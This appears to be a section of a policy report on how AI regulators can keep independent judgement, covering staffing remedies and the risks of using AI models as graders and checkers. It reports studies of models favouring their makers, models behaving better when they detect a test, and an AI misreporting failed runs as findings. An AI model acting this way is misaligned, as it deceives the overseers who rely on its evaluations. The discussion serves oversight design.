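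Higher pay is the only remedy here that should bring in expertise without driving any away. It would make officials less dependent on a later job in industry and let the government require a cooling-off period without deterring as many applicants. Paying 50 testers $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is two and a half times CAISI's budget but trivial for the companies if they paid it through a levy. The salary would still be only a third of what Mukunda thinks these people could earn. Some recruits would come from METR and other outside evaluators, which would then be less able to check the government's work. Higher pay also can't prevent the kind of leniency Agarwal and colleagues found, which had nothing to do with personal gain.

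Secondments bring in people who know how a developer works now, and a government can arrange them much faster than it can train its own experts. Canada's exchange programme aims to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service, including some from technology companies, according to von Knebel. But someone who will return to a developer next year has a reason not to upset it. Officials could let secondees build tests and explain how training works, but keep them out of decisions about their employer or its rivals. That would waste some of their knowledge, since the person best able to spot a company's misleading claim may be its own employee. The regulator also loses secondees' knowledge when they leave, unless permanent staff have worked beside them and can run the tests alone.

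Legal rights of access would stop a company from using access as a reward for friendly treatment. Third Way warns that developers can abandon a voluntary scheme at any time, so a tester that depends on one may hesitate to criticise them. A law can guarantee access to a model, its internal test results and the staff who ran the tests, but it can't make those staff volunteer that everyone at the company is worried about a different test. Losing some of that candour is probably tolerable if supervisors keep talking to engineers informally and use their legal powers only when a company refuses to cooperate. Officials would also hold more secrets, which would make them a target for spies. They could reduce that risk by examining a model's inner workings at the company's offices instead of taking a copy away, but they would then be working on the company's computers and, to some extent, on its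 terms.

The banking evidence supports paired teams more strongly than any other remedy. A developer could have a permanent team of supervisors that knows it well and a second team, from a different agency or country, that examines it on a fixed schedule. The second team would write its conclusions before reading the permanent team's. If it kept giving worse ratings, as federal bank supervisors did, somebody would have to find out why. The second team might be too harsh because it knew less, so a government shouldn't assume that the stricter team is right.

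Pairing needs more of the people who are hardest to hire. If only 20 people in a government can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and half of them are repeating their colleagues' work, the government will examine fewer models. Supervisors could save effort by having the second team repeat only the judgements that mattered most to a release, plus a random sample of the rest. Britain and the United States could also act as each other's second team, but for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 they would have had only one team between them.

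## Can a regulator's judgement stay its own when AI systems do the checking?

A second team of officials is expensive, and even two teams can't read everything a frontier developer produces. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its security incidents, and a person reading one a minute would need more than 4,000 working years to read them all. Regulators will therefore want AI to read filings and logs, run tests, grade the answers and draft findings, and much of that AI will come from companies they oversee.

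An agency could avoid this by using a weaker model from someone else, but weaker models tend to underrate stronger ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models marked other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave too little credit to models more accurate than themselves, because a marker can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A regulator that used an old model to measure a new one's knowledge of dangerous chemistry might therefore underestimate that knowledge. The strongest models are also cheap for governments to try. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for $1.

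### What regulators use now

Little is publicly known about how AISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit or the EU AI Office use AI in their own work. AISI's Inspect software lets users have one model grade another's answers, but this doesn't show which models AISI itself relies on, or for which judgements.

In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an AI assistant that helps staff summarise reports of side effects and review plans for clinical trials. Press reports said that Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude. The next month, CNN reported employees' complaints that Elsa had made up studies. Using Claude created no obvious conflict of interest for the FDA, because it doesn't oversee Anthropic as a frontier developer, but a body that tests Claude and also uses Claude to grade the tests would have one.

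### A tool that the supplier controls

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how little control outsiders have over a model they reach through its developer. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with filters that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the filters flagged a prompt, some independent testers got a refusal and others got an answer from an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

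Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its questions on biology and cybersecurity. Regulators most need help in subjects like these. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic had good reason to filter questions on biology and cybersecurity and could exempt a government agency, but the agency would then depend on an exemption the company could withdraw.

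Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want to expose its private questions. A regulator with secret test questions would also have to choose between exposing them and not running the test.

The government can also take a tool away, as it did in 2026 with its export controls and its order against Anthropic's models. An agency that had built its reviews around Claude would have had to rebuild them because of a dispute it had no part in.

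### Does an AI judge favour its maker?

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat the companies that made them more favourably. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They then used 25 prompts to ask 21 of those companies' models about the stories, and scored how favourable each response was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than expected, given how other models discussed those controversies and how these models discussed other companies. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

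xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no loyalty and 1 means total loyalty. An official reading a single answer would probably never notice a tilt this small. In one of the more extreme examples, the researchers gave a DeepSeek model an article about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no and called the claim unsubstantiated. An official could defend that answer, so detecting the pattern takes hundreds of stories.

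Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended their models to treat them differently from other companies. For a regulator using a supplier's model to summarise complaints against that supplier, the cause matters less than the effect on the summary. Switching to a rival's model may not produce a fair summary either. The test measures a difference in treatment, so it can't show whether a model is too kind to its maker or too hard on everyone else.

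A related worry is that models prefer text like their own, whoever it is about. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. It found self-preference in every model, though only weakly in some, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. Greater capability didn't reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

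Some of this may occur because a judge that can't solve a problem also can't tell that its own answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating four earlier experiments, replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge chose that answer just as often, it wasn't favouring itself. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

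On a reading test, for example, one small Llama model chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. The bias remained in some tests. On one test of general helpfulness, the smallest Qwen models showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers, while a 32-billion-parameter version showed an excess of 12 percentage points. This fits the report that greater capability doesn't solve the problem.

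A regulator should buy a more capable judge if the problem is ignorance, but one from a different family of models if the problem is self-preference.

Self-preference could also affect whose evidence a regulator believes. Suppose a developer uses its model to write a safety case, an outside critic writes a better rebuttal without AI, and the regulator asks the same model to compare them. The model may rate the safety case higher because it wrote it.

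### Errors that models share

A regulator might hope that a second company's model would catch the first one's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

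If two models agree on 90% of questions and chance alone would make them agree on 80%, *κ* is 0.5. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

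Kim and colleagues found similar results on other data. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

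Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 10% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 6% of all questions produce a shared mistake that nobody notices. The second model still exposes 70% of the first one's errors, so it is worth having. It helps less with a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an AI system is dangerous. There is only one possible wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree, and the second exposes only half of the first one's errors.

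These studies used exam-style questions and models much weaker than those of late 2026, and neither shows why models tend to make the same errors. Models might share more or fewer mistakes when they assess a safety case. Until somebody measures this, an agency shouldn't treat agreement between two companies' models as two independent opinions. If a developer and its regulator check the same release with the same model, they unintentionally raise the share of copied judgements in the earlier formula.

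### Models that can tell they are being tested

Models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports very tentative results from a quick experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when told that it was in a test, while its predecessor's behaviour hardly changed.

When models can detect that they are being tested, a good result is weakened more than a bad one. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and safe models always pass a certain test. If dangerous models pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If they detect the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. The official sees the same clean report in both cases and can't tell from it which figure applies. An AI checker creates the same problem,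 because it may work more carefully on cases it identifies as audits.

### Whether officials keep forming their own view

Even an accurate and stable tool could weaken a regulator if officials stopped thinking about its answers. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a clear risk that people will eventually rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is about regulated firms. Asking the AI for its reasons is a weak defence because, as they point out, a model will give a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

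The best-known experiments on civil servants are more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe three studies in the Netherlands in which people made a hypothetical decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two studies had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three studies.

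In the second study, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system had made them more careful. Similarly, an official who believes a company acts responsibly may be more likely to accept a favourable AI assessment of it than an unfavourable one.

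These experiments tested single decisions with simple predictions, so they can't show what happens to an official who works beside a fluent and usually correct assistant for two years. Evidence from medicine is less reassuring. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before it was introduced. The study was observational, so the drop may have had other causes. But if model testers lost skill in the same way, an agency would be less able to notice when its tool had gone wrong.

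### What a small agency could gain

The case for using AI anyway is strong. Suppose a developer hands over a million transcripts, ten of which show a model doing something dangerous. Five officials reading 200 each a day would read 15,000 in three weeks and have a 14% chance of seeing any of the ten. An AI that read them all and recognised 70% of the dangerous ones would find seven. If it also raised a false alarm on one transcript in a thousand, the officials could read all the false alarms in a day. They would still judge every flagged case themselves, and they would be far better informed despite the tool's obvious flaws.

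AI could also narrow the expertise gap that low government pay creates. A generalist could ask a model what a training method does, or have it compare two drafts of a safety report and list every number that changed. For some technical work, AI may already be better than the experts an agency can't afford. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

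That work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme and used public benchmarks to determine which methods worked. Chen and colleagues warn that automated research is more dangerous where fallible human judgement is the only check, because errors can pass unnoticed. This matters for regulators because much of their work can be checked only by human judgement.

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group, suggest which work AI systems can do and which still needs people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing experiments and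 interpreting results. In one experiment, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A regulator that published a report with this kind of error would understate what a model can do. But Epoch now leaves some of its basic charts to AI, because the results are usually good enough.

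If the agency could buy only the public model, its tools would still be weaker than the company's. Anthropic had Mythos 5 without Fable 5's filters, and a regulator would need the right to use that version to check the company's work with equal tools.

### Authority over systems that people cannot fully assess

An AI may one day give officials verdicts that are usually right, but for reasons nobody in the agency can follow. Rost draws on several political philosophers to ask when such a system could rightly hold power. If officials always do what an AI tool recommends, it has much the same power as an official, even though it holds no office.

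Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers the best argument for a regulator to follow an AI system's advice. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directions act better on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A regulator can judge the record of a tool that finds software flaws, because engineers can confirm each flaw. Warnings about catastrophes leave no comparable record, because if the regulator blocks a model and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

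David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to be in charge. His objection applies even to an AI with a perfect record. The AI might correctly estimate that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, but that estimate doesn't settle whether the public should bear the risk for the sake of better medicine.

John Rawls held that political power needs a justification that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit held that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them without effective control, even if that power is never abused. A developer that loses its licence because of an argument no judge can assess has no real way to contest the decision, and neither do citizens put at risk by a wrongly approved model.

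Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six conditions and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's remit and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two, identified using Rawls's and Pettit's ideas, need new theory.

One reply is that people already control many things they don't understand. Legislators can't check a central bank's models, but they can watch inflation and change the bank's mandate. People can also check a long calculation that they couldn't have devised. A regulator could rely on this by refusing any model whose developer can't break its safety case into steps people can verify. Officials could then keep their authority without fully understanding the system.

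This reply works as long as officials can check the important steps. If the case for approving a model rests on a claim that only another AI can evaluate, such as "this model has no hidden aims", officials can still refuse approval. They would keep real authority over the decision but lose the ability to make it well, because they wouldn't know whether they were preventing a disaster or withholding a safe and useful technology.

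### Which safeguards would help

Using several suppliers helps most with the risk that a system is withdrawn, because one company or one political dispute is less likely to stop all the agency's work. It also lets the agency avoid using a developer's model in that developer's own case. It probably does less to make the judgements independent, given the figures on shared errors.

A model that runs on the government's own machines can't change without the agency's knowledge, and the supplier can't see the agency's secret test questions. The simplest choice is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best one for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. Open-weight models also struggled with Epoch's tasks, even the well-defined ones, and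 an American agency may not want to judge American models with a Chinese one. A fixed model may be more useful as a reference. Every week, the agency could run the same set of old cases through it and through a supplier's newer model, and investigate if the supplier's answers suddenly changed.

Blind human re-checks, in which officials judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict, protect both the finding and the officials' skills. But when faults are rare, checking at random takes a lot of work. If an AI reads 10,000 transcripts and misses 20 of the 100 dangerous ones, officials would have to read about 1,400 of the transcripts it cleared for a 95% chance of finding even one. Officials can test the AI with less work by planting known faults. If it missed 20 of 100 planted cases, its true miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 13% and 29%. The planted cases would have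 to look real, or the AI might treat them differently.

Agencies could also publish how often officials disagree with the AI, broken down by developer to reveal any favouritism. A low rate could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. Agencies could distinguish between these explanations by randomly choosing, for each case, whether the official sees the AI's verdict before judging. Suppose officials disagree with the AI in 12% of cases when they judge blind, but in only 3% when they have seen its verdict. Seeing the verdict would then eliminate three-quarters of their disagreements. Someone would still have to review those cases to find out who was right, because officials may make fewer mistakes by deferring to the AI if it is the better judge.
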